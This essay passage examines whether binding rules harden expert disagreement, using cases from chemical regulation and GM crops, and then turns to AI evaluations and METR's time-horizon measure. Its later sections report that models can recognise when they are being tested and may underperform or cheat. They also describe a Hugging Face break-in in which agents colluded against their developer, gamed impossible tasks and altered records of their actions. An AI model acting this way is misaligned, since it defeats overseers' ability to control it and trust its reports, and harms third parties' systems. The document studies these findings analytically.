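In these cases, the tests that narrowed disagreement differed from the others in several ways. There are too few cases to show how much each difference matters, and they apply to AI only by analogy.

- The experts had decided how to read the result. LIGO's physicists had agreed on what a signal should look like, and biologists broadly agreed that bacteria which could not infect mice with polyoma would be reassuring. The BPA scientists agreed on how to run the experiment but not on what would count as harm.
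- The test examined the disputed step directly. Researchers could give mice the altered bacteria and see whether they fell ill. A risk assessment has to build up the chance of a rare accident from many smaller estimates, and a change in a rat's ovary is several steps away from a human disease.
- Both sides accepted a check on the test itself. LIGO's planted signals worked because the people searching for waves regarded them as realistic. Estradiol did not do the same for the BPA rats, since critics could still call the animals insensitive.
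- Other people could repeat the work with a change. Many laboratories handled K-12 and could look for trouble in their own way. Nobody has spent another $30 million to repeat CLARITY-BPA with a different strain of rat.
- A result could change part of a policy. NIH could lower the containment for one kind of experiment and keep it for others, and a nuclear plant could replace one pump. The FDA had already declared BPA safe, so accepting harm at the lowest dose would have meant reversing its whole position.
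- The people who had to accept the result could gain from agreeing. Biologists wanted to get back to work, and plant engineers wanted to find faults before an accident did. This feature is also a reason for caution, because people who share an interest may agree too easily, and the critics of recombinant DNA suspected exactly that.

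## The argument that binding rules harden disagreement

Biologists found it easier to accept that their laboratory bacteria were harmless because doing so let them get back to work. A binding rule can instead make a finding harder to accept. If a law takes a product off the market once a test shows harm, the product's makers have a reason to attack the test, and their opponents have a reason to defend even a weak test.

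The argument that rules harden disagreement among experts has four steps:

1. A binding rule attaches costs to a factual finding.
2. The people who would bear those costs spend money on contesting the finding.
3. Courts and rule-making procedures reward them for contesting it.
4. Experts' judgements depend partly on their role, their employer and their values, so the contest spreads from the lawyers to the scientists.

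There is good evidence that rules make disagreement louder. The evidence that they move experts' beliefs further apart is much weaker.

### What a finding costs

Suppose failing a voluntary escape test would cost Larch, an imaginary AI company, $20 million in embarrassment. For $10 million, Larch could hire consultants to criticize the test, which would cut the chance that people believe the result by 5 percentage points. That would save Larch $1 million on average, less than the consultants' fee, so it wouldn't hire them. If a law then barred the sale of models that fail, and failure cost $500 million, the same consultants would save Larch $25 million on average. Larch would hire them, even though nobody had learned anything new about the test.

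Something like this happened in the United States in the late 1970s, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a general policy on chemicals that might cause cancer. Until then the agency had argued over chemicals one at a time. Under the proposal, positive results in animals could be enough to classify a chemical as a cancer risk and strictly limit workers' exposure to it. The 1978 hearings lasted two months and drew more participants than any in the agency's history, according to *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (Lynn, 1986). More than 90 companies and trade associations formed the American Industrial Health Council in response to the proposal. In 1983 the council proposed a central board of scientists to review every regulatory agency's risk assessments. A congressman introduced a bill to create the board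 but withdrew it the next year, after environmental groups, the American Chemical Society and several prominent scientists had criticised it. OSHA never put its cancer policy into practice.

However, companies also contest findings when they face no prospect of a rule. American tobacco companies began their public campaign against the evidence on smoking and cancer in January 1954, more than a decade before the first federal law on cigarette labels, because the evidence alone threatened their sales. Companies facing a costly rule may also comply instead of fighting. Electronics firms spent their money on ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs because they expected the limits to last. A rule is therefore most likely to lead companies to fund challenges to the evidence when they think they can still defeat the rule.

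### How American procedure takes expert claims apart

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, has studied how scientific claims fare in American regulatory agencies. Jasanoff (1992) calls the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "perennially embattled" because it needed scientific credibility while sceptical outsiders constantly examined its research. A risk estimate contains many small judgements, such as which tumours to count and how to estimate human risk from doses given to rats. Scientists usually accept each other's reasonable judgements, but an American agency has to publish its reasoning, answer objections and defend the result in court, where opposing lawyers can attack each judgement as arbitrary. Jasanoff argued in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that this adversarial process is good at picking apart scientific claims but poor at restoring agreement.

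Two court rulings gave opponents of regulation good reason to dispute risk estimates. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a "significant" risk. The main opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would not be significant but that a one-in-a-thousand chance might be. OSHA did not issue the benzene limit again until 1987. In 1983 a federal appeals court overturned a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation, partly because the estimate of cancer risk came from a single experiment with about 240 rats at the relevant dose, although toxicologists would have considered that a large group.

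*Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Jasanoff and two colleagues, compared the United States with Britain, France and West Germany. The European governments settled most scientific questions in private with advisers and industry, and their experts had far fewer public disputes. All four countries still regulated many of the same chemicals with similar strictness. This supports the claim that procedure affects how much experts quarrel in public, but it does not show what the European experts thought privately.

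Court cases also exaggerate disagreement because each side chooses its own experts. Suppose 100 toxicologists estimate the chance that a chemical causes cancer, and most answer between 30 and 50 percent. The manufacturer calls the one who said 5 percent as a witness, and the union calls the one who said 95. Onlookers hear a difference of 90 percentage points, although no toxicologist has changed their mind. Lawyers are also sometimes right to attack an expert's claims. FDA inspectors found Upjohn's unfavourable studies of Panalba only because the agency was fighting the company over the drug.

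### Employers and values

The dispute might be confined to lawyers if experts' judgements did not depend on who paid them. Lynn tested whether they did by interviewing 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace hazards) who worked for industry, government or universities. The interviews covered assumptions that OSHA's cancer policy had made controversial.

Lynn asked whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. The National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence either way. Eighty percent of industry scientists believed in thresholds, compared with 37 percent of government scientists and 61 percent of university scientists. Lynn also asked whether a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in animals should be considered a carcinogenic risk to people. Among industry scientists, 27 percent agreed,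 compared with 69 percent in government and 52 percent at universities. These beliefs also correlated with politics. Among those who had voted for Jimmy Carter or Ronald Reagan in 1980, 63 percent of those who believed in thresholds had chosen Reagan, compared with about 30 percent of those who doubted them.

Other surveys found the same pattern. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology for *Intuitive Toxicology*. Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals less harmful than those in universities and government did. They were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people, but when a test showed that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to people. This reversal is hard to explain by a general opinion about animal tests.

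*Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) again found that British toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. The British toxicologists also disagreed considerably about a chemical's toxicity after reading the same technical summaries. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in it than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal bodies or private laboratories or as business consultants.

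None of these surveys shows that employers changed anyone's mind. A toxicologist who thinks chemicals are mostly safe may prefer to work for a chemical company, and the company may prefer to hire that toxicologist. Lynn controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background, but not for what people believed before they took the job. No one surveyed the same scientists before OSHA proposed its policy, so the surveys cannot show that the policy widened the gap. In Lynn's sample, 89 percent of the industry scientists supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, so they were not simply hostile to regulation.

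The answers may also exaggerate differences in belief. A scientist who has to say yes or no to "this substance is a carcinogen" will consider what happens if the answer is wrong. Let F be the harm done by a false alarm and M the harm done by missing a real hazard. It makes sense to say yes if the probability p that the substance is dangerous satisfies

p > F/(F + M)

If missing a hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a scientist should call the chemical hazardous at any probability above 10 percent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. Two scientists who both put the probability at 30 percent will therefore give opposite answers if one uses the first threshold and the other uses the second. Philosophers call this inductive risk. A rule can create a new disagreement this way without changing what anyone believes about the chemical, because it makes a false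 alarm expensive for one scientist's employer and not for the other's. A survey that asked for probabilities would show that the two still agree.

Slovic's *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* adds that scientists' values affect their views most when they work at the limits of their expertise. If so, values should have an especially strong effect on judgements about future AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) asserts that AI researchers discount the technology's dangers partly because regulation threatens their livelihoods, but it does not measure this. Amodei runs an AI company and asks for binding rules, which fits poorly with a simple version of the claim.

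*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a related difference among AI experts. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with the term. Reading about safety may have made the first group more worried, or they may have read more about it because they were already worried.

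### Disliking the remedy

A rule might also affect the beliefs of people who have no money at stake. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people deny some problems because they dislike the remedies usually proposed for them.

In one of their four studies, American Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as limits on emissions, and others about one based on the free market, such as profitable green technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who read about regulation accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. The Democrats' answers hardly depended on the remedy. Another of the studies found the same tendency on the other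 side of politics, where people who favoured gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The 33-point difference among Republicans is very large for an effect of a few sentences, which is a reason to run larger studies. The researchers told Duke Today (2014), their university's news service, that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture. Later tests of related ideas have been discouraging. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, surveyed 4,000 American adults. Some could keep money instead of giving it to a climate charity, which gave them a selfish reason to decide that climate change was not a problem. Contrary to the hypothesis, the study found no sign that this made them more likely to deny it. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*,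 an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports a failed replication of another well-known result, that conservatives become more favourable to environmental protection when the appeal rests on conservative values. Neither study tested solution aversion itself, so Campbell and Kay's result may still hold, but it needs more evidence.

Campbell and Kay also tested members of the public. Experts know far more about the evidence, which could protect them from solution aversion or give them better excuses for it. Someone could test this by showing AI researchers the same alarming evaluation result, then telling half that the company must fix the fault before release and the other half that all such research must stop. If researchers who disliked a halt found the result less convincing when a halt was the remedy, that would be direct evidence of hardening among experts.

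### The excess of objectivity

Sarewitz, who used the Florida recount to argue that procedure can end a technical dispute, thinks experts would disagree even if they were all honest and nobody paid them. On complicated questions, researchers produce more facts than anyone can combine, and each side can build a sound case from the facts that fit its values. Because of this "excess of objectivity", as Sarewitz calls it, more research gives both sides more material for their cases.

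Scientific disciplines make this worse because scientists in each one study the part of the problem they care about. In one of Sarewitz's examples, oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by timing loud sounds as they crossed the ocean, but biologists feared the sounds would harm whales. The National Research Council reviewed the question and could neither confirm nor rule out harm to marine mammals. The oceanographers took the review as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their objections. For Sarewitz, a scientist's discipline is a kind of conflict of interest that disclosure cannot remove.

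Sarewitz also argues that experts become less certain as the political stakes rise. For more than a decade, scientists working for the US Department of Energy estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the department planned to bury nuclear waste. That rate was low enough to meet the safety standard. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department dug a tunnel and found traces of radioactive material from Cold War bomb tests, which meant some water had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated a combined range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Later attempts to repeat the measurements gave inconsistent results.

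Sarewitz thinks controversy created the uncertainty in this case. It is at least as plausible that it exposed existing uncertainty. The earlier scientists had agreed on a figure that suited their employer, and it was probably too low. When a rule brings in critics and the range of estimates widens, as it did at Yucca Mountain, the experts may disagree more because they understand the problem better.

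The excess of objectivity is a good explanation of why facts alone seldom end a dispute, but Sarewitz gives only examples of it, no measurements. Nor does it imply that every selection of facts is equally good. In 2001 the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported in *Nature* that genes from genetically modified (GM) maize had spread into native varieties in Mexico, where planting GM maize was illegal. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, called their methods worthless. Allison Snow, an ecologist who studies how genes spread, thought the finding that the genes were present was well supported, but that the science behind the more alarming claim, that the genes were moving around unpredictably, was not very good. Although the two disciplines cared about different things, they agreed about one of the paper's main faults.

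### GM crops in Europe

GM crops are the most useful test of whether binding rules harden disagreement, because Europe and the United States regulated the same technology very differently. Most of these crops tolerate a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide.

In the European Union, nobody may grow or sell a GM crop without approval. The applicant submits its studies, the food safety authority EFSA assesses the risks, and national governments vote. The governments almost never reach the required majority for or against approval, so the decision falls to the European Commission. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules.

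The law also gave governments a reason to argue about science. A country that wanted to ban an approved crop had to present new evidence that it was dangerous. Austria, France, Germany, Hungary and others banned MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved in 1998. EFSA repeatedly found that the evidence did not justify the bans. Some of these governments probably cared at least as much about organic farming, the power of seed companies or their voters' dislike of the crops, but those were not legal grounds for a ban.

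In 2015 the EU changed the law to let countries ban the growing of GM crops for reasons such as farming policy or land use. Seventeen countries and four regions opted out within months, and none had to claim that GM maize was unsafe. The opt-outs settled much of the argument over growing the crops, although governments still deadlocked over approving imports. This suggests that the earlier rule caused some of the scientific conflict, because countries could object only by claiming that the crops were dangerous.

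Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* describes the same confusion in a food co-operative in Indiana. Its author, a philosopher of science on the co-op's board, found that local biologists shared the other members' enthusiasm for sustainable farming and dislike of industrial agriculture, but disagreed with them about GM crops. The philosopher concluded that the wider argument is mostly about whether food should be a commodity for a global market or part of a local culture and ecosystem. Experts who support GM crops also rely on surveys of farmers, which reflect real conditions but often have weak methods, while experts who oppose them rely on controlled experiments, which are more rigorous but may not show what an ordinary farmer would experience.

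### The Séralini study and the trials that followed

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a two-year study of 200 rats in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. Some of the rats ate NK603, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, and others drank water containing Roundup. The paper reported more tumours and earlier deaths among these rats than among the controls, and included photographs of rats with very large growths.

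Each group contained only 10 rats of each sex, and the strain often develops tumours in old age. Suppose that 60 percent of untreated females would get a tumour within two years. In a group of 10, eight or more would have tumours by chance about one time in six. The study had nine treated groups, so the chance that at least one would reach that number is about 81 percent. In a group of 50, at least 80 percent of the rats would have tumours by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

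EFSA and several national agencies rejected the paper's conclusions within weeks. The journal retracted it in November 2013, saying that the results were inconclusive but that there was no sign of fraud. Another journal republished it in 2014. Monsanto, which made both the maize and the weedkiller, had worked behind the scenes to get the paper retracted, according to company documents that came out in American lawsuits in 2017. The documents also showed that the editor of the journal that retracted the paper had held a consulting contract with the company. Séralini's supporters therefore had some reason to distrust the retraction, but the small groups of 10 were a weakness in the study regardless of Monsanto's involvement.

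Kenya banned imports of GM food two months after the paper appeared and kept the ban for ten years. In 2013 the EU made 90-day feeding trials in rats compulsory for new GM crops. Public bodies also paid for new experiments:

| Project | Funder | Maize | Longest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | EU | MON810 | One year |
| GMO90+ | France | MON810 and NK603 | Six months |
| G-TwYST | EU | NK603 | Two years |

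None of the three found that the maize harmed the rats. The French trial was too short to test a claim about tumours in old rats, but G-TwYST lasted as long as Séralini's study and used groups of 50 for its cancer tests. The GRACE and G-TwYST scientists also published their data and invited critics and companies to comment on their plans. They concluded that routine feeding trials add little unless earlier tests have found something suspicious. The EU had promised to review its 90-day requirement but left it in place for years.

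The trials seem to have changed few declared positions. Séralini did not withdraw his claim. Colleagues from his group had already argued that ordinary laboratory feed contains enough pesticide to hide an effect, much as critics of the bisphenol A study complained about contaminated controls. The German campaign group Testbiotech accused GRACE's scientists of having ties to industry and dismissing inconvenient results. France and Germany continued to refuse to grow the maize. Most toxicologists had rejected the 2012 paper from the start, so the trials gave them little reason to change their minds either.

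Nobody surveyed the same experts before and after the trials. The case shows that the disputants resisted new evidence, which is one meaning of hardening, but not that the EU's law caused the resistance. Some opponents would have distrusted the crops under any law.

### The United States

The United States decided in 1992 to regulate food from GM plants much like other food. Companies could consult the FDA before selling it, and nearly all did, but the law did not require approval. GM varieties now make up more than 90 percent of the maize, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant.

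Americans were only somewhat more relaxed about GM food than Europeans, even though US rules were less strict. This is evidence against strict rules being the main cause of hardened opinion. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2019 and 2020, 38 percent of Americans and 62 percent of Italians called GM food unsafe. An earlier Pew survey, published in January 2015, found that 37 percent of American adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

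Europeans' worries about GM ingredients seem to have eased under the EU's strict law. In 2010, 66 percent of people in the EU said they were worried about them. In 2019, when people could choose up to five concerns from a list, 27 percent chose GM ingredients. The change of question may explain much of that fall, but there is little sign here that the law was making people steadily more frightened.

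### Gene editing

Gene editing, a newer technique, gave European governments a chance to start again. It changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the GM law. Many plant scientists objected that breeders could legally produce similar changes at random with radiation or chemicals. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments agreed on a text in December 2025.

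Under this text, a plant with no more than 20 genetic changes of certain kinds counts as equivalent to a conventional one and is exempt from most of the GM law. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers do not qualify. More heavily altered plants still need a risk assessment and approval, and countries can still ban their cultivation. The text went to both institutions for formal adoption in 2026, and its main provisions were to apply two years after it became law, so it is too early to know how it affects opinion.

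The new line soon led to its own scientific dispute. France's food safety agency argued that the criteria for equivalence lacked a sound scientific basis, since even a small change can have a large effect on a plant. EFSA reviewed the same criteria in 2024 and found them scientifically justified. The hardening argument predicts such a dispute, because a company whose plant meets the criteria avoids years of assessment. Yet France and Italy, which had both refused to grow GM maize, came to support the looser rules, while Austria and Hungary remained opposed. The supporters talked mostly about drought, pesticides and competition with other countries, and did not say that the feeding trials had persuaded them.

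### Rules that avoid the contested finding

If rules harden disagreement by making costs depend on a disputed finding, legislators can make the costs depend on something else. The Center for Progressive Reform's *If Not Science, Then What?* (2008) recommends technology-based standards, which require companies to reduce pollution as far as available equipment allows. The regulator then needs to know how well the equipment works, but not exactly how dangerous the pollution is.

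American air pollution law has tried basing limits on the danger a pollutant poses and basing them on what the best plants achieve. From 1970 the EPA had to set limits on toxic air pollutants according to their danger, and in 20 years it regulated only seven. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants and told the agency to require existing plants to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 percent. The agency would examine any remaining danger about eight years later. Within 15 years it had issued standards for most of the industries that emitted these pollutants. Companies and environmental groups still sued, and in 2007 a court threw out the standards for brick kilns because the agency had misjudged what the best kilns achieved. But disputes about what kilns achieve are easier to settle than disputes about how many people will get cancer from a very small dose of a pollutant.

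A similar AI law might require every developer to contain its agents as securely as the few most careful companies do. A pessimist would object that even the industry's best containment may be far from good enough, and that there may not be time to check again eight years later, as there is with kilns.

### What happens after a rule takes effect

The hardening argument is mainly about disputes before a rule takes effect or while people still hope to overturn it. Attitudes often soften afterwards. Ireland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and other workplaces in March 2004. When the same Irish smokers were surveyed before and after the ban, support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13 percent to 46 percent. Support rose much less among smokers in Britain, which had no such ban yet. In Stockholm, fewer than 40 percent of residents supported a charge for driving into the city before a trial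 began in January 2006. A narrow majority voted to keep the charge that September, after traffic had fallen by about a fifth, and by 2011 support had reached about 70 percent.

Experience explains some of this, since drivers could see that the roads were emptier. But the psychologist Kristin Laurin found signs that attitudes can change before people experience a rule. For a 2018 paper, Laurin surveyed people in San Francisco shortly before and after the city restricted the sale of water in plastic bottles, and found opponents less hostile just after the restriction took effect. Laurin also questioned smokers in Ontario after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. They remembered having smoked less in those places than they had reported before the ban. Laurin's explanation is that people rationalise a situation once it becomes real, because they have to live with it.

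In July 2016 Vermont became the first American state to require labels on GM food. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country and found that the labels reduced opposition to GM food by 19 percent. Critics of labelling had warned that it would frighten people, but the labels may instead have given shoppers a feeling of control.

These studies measured what the public thought of a policy or a product, so they are only indirect evidence about experts. They also leave out rules that failed, such as Prohibition, which Americans repealed after 13 years, so they probably overstate how often people come to accept a rule. For experts, the more relevant effect may be financial. Once a company has paid to comply, it has less to gain from hiring consultants to dispute the finding behind the rule, and it may want the rule enforced against competitors that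 have not paid.

The intensity of a public conflict is also a poor guide to what experts believe. Campaigners, governments and companies fought over GM food for decades, while 88 percent of the scientists in Pew's survey considered it safe. Opinion may have varied between fields, and in 2015 about 300 researchers signed a statement denying that there was any consensus. Still, a bitter argument over a rule can continue without dividing most of the scientists. In AI, by contrast, the leading researchers were already divided before there were any binding rules.

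## AI evaluations as shared tests

Researchers already run many evaluations of AI systems, although no law requires most of them. If binding rules are to narrow the dispute over AI by producing evidence, that evidence will have to come from tests like these. In earlier disputes, the tests that narrowed disagreement examined the disputed claim directly, and experts had agreed beforehand how to interpret the results. AI tests come close to this when they measure whether a model can complete a well-defined task. They do much worse on the questions that divide optimists from pessimists, such as whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere.

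### Measuring AI by how long people take

The best-known shared measure is METR's time horizon, which rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the *AI 2027* team called it the best benchmark available for forecasting very capable AI. People who doubt such forecasts often start by disputing the measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR's staff collect tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. For most of these, they pay skilled people to attempt the task and average the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation,

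P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of completing a 2-hour task, an 80 percent chance with a 30-minute task and a 20 percent chance with an 8-hour task.

A 2-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people. An AI with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person does in 2 hours, because the people METR times are new to each project and so work more slowly than an experienced employee would, and the tasks leave out vague instructions and difficult colleagues.

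Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them tenfold in a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. These models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and they are getting better at work that is hard to score.

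Models still did badly on some tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, one of the main optimists, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. An optimist can therefore accept that models have a 27-hour time horizon on checkable work and still expect slow progress in the rest of the economy.

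### Why the measurements are less certain

Kinniment and colleagues also concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of the tasks it was then using were that long. Measuring how long people take to complete long tasks is also expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR relied on estimates for the others. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million.

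The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although the models had not changed.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Increasing a time horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The horizon's doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in those estimates could make a single model's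 horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

These checks suggest that experts can trust the trend more than any single measurement. That is enough to narrow an argument about whether AI is improving quickly, but not enough to apply a legal threshold to a particular model. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a law restricted models with horizons above 24 hours, the developer could cite this measurement to argue that the model was well within the limit, and a critic could cite it to argue that the model was far over.

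### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation of how a model tends to behave is informative only if the model would behave the same way when it wasn't being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model would pick out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then.

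If models can detect when they are being tested, a pessimist has good reason to discount a pass that reassures an optimist, and repeating the same test does not help settle their disagreement.

Evaluators can also check whether test results are misleading. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. This review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and uncovered many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions for the same purpose. These checks work only if the model writes down its real reasons and the developer answers honestly. Optimists will probably find them sufficient for today's models, while pessimists will ask how long they will remain sufficient.

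### From the test to ordinary work

Experts also disagree about how well test scores predict what AI can do in an ordinary job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates of task length for the same models were 33 times the length of tasks agents could handle in OpenAI's own work and 41 times the length in Google's. For the most capable models in September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

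The size of this gap depends heavily on the required reliability. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon at 50 percent reliability was probably between two and three hours. METR's highest figure for public models at that reliability, 27 hours, is about ten times as long. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the ratio is far smaller than 133. An optimist who thinks businesses need reliable workers will prefer the 80 percent figure, while a pessimist may prefer the 50 percent figure because an agent that fails half the time can still do great harm when it succeeds.

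The two sides can also disagree about the trend in the same data. OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and their success rate doubled over the next seven months. But Naam found that the length of task they could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the tasks were impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be far ahead of both companies.

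### The Hugging Face investigation

The best crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of a real case of misbehaviour by AI agents, the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents hoped that learning how the scoring worked would help them pass anyway. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was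 outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

These findings do not meet the crux as worded. METR was the right kind of evaluator, but Wijk and colleagues asked what the agents had done and why, not whether they could copy themselves and survive an attempt to shut them down. Their main findings include no such conclusion. Activity on the message board declined as many of the agents' runs ended. A generous reader might count breaking into another company's systems as acquiring resources, but the question also required the other two abilities.

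A pessimist can reply that the missing abilities matter less than the behaviour. The crux was about what models can do, while the incident showed that they tend to cooperate against their developer's wishes without being told to. An optimist can accept every finding and conclude that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks inside a leaky network, which engineers can fix. LeCun and Amodei had already taken these positions on the incident, and the investigation gave each of them more details to cite. After reading it, though, an optimist can hardly maintain that the agents got into Hugging Face by accident, and a pessimist has little basis for saying that they were trying to seize power.

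The 2023 participants' crux might have been more useful if they had also agreed on what to conclude from partial results. For example, they could have estimated the risk of catastrophe if a model copied itself but failed to evade shutdown, or if agents escaped a test without trying to stay out. Nobody appears to have asked the original 22 participants how the incident changed their estimates.

### What makes an evaluator credible

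The crux also depended on an evaluator that both sides would trust. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They stood by their findings but disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

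One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law require this after serious incidents. METR also wants investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would cover which training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work, and could take months.

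Redactions were a bigger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Skeptics therefore have to accept METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see.

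Optimists may also point out that Cotra and Greenblatt had written about the danger of an AI takeover before they investigated OpenAI. This gives doubters an easy way to dismiss their findings, though it doesn't make them wrong. The 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study avoided this problem by including people from both sides. An AI investigation that included a colleague of LeCun's would be harder for optimists to dismiss.

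### A laboratory trial of biological risk

Some narrower disputes about AI's risks are easier to test. Many pessimists fear that AI will help people with little training make biological weapons. Models do well on written tests of biology, but laboratory work also requires practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI made up for this lack of skill. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and randomly gave half of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters, and the people judging the results did not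 know who had used AI.

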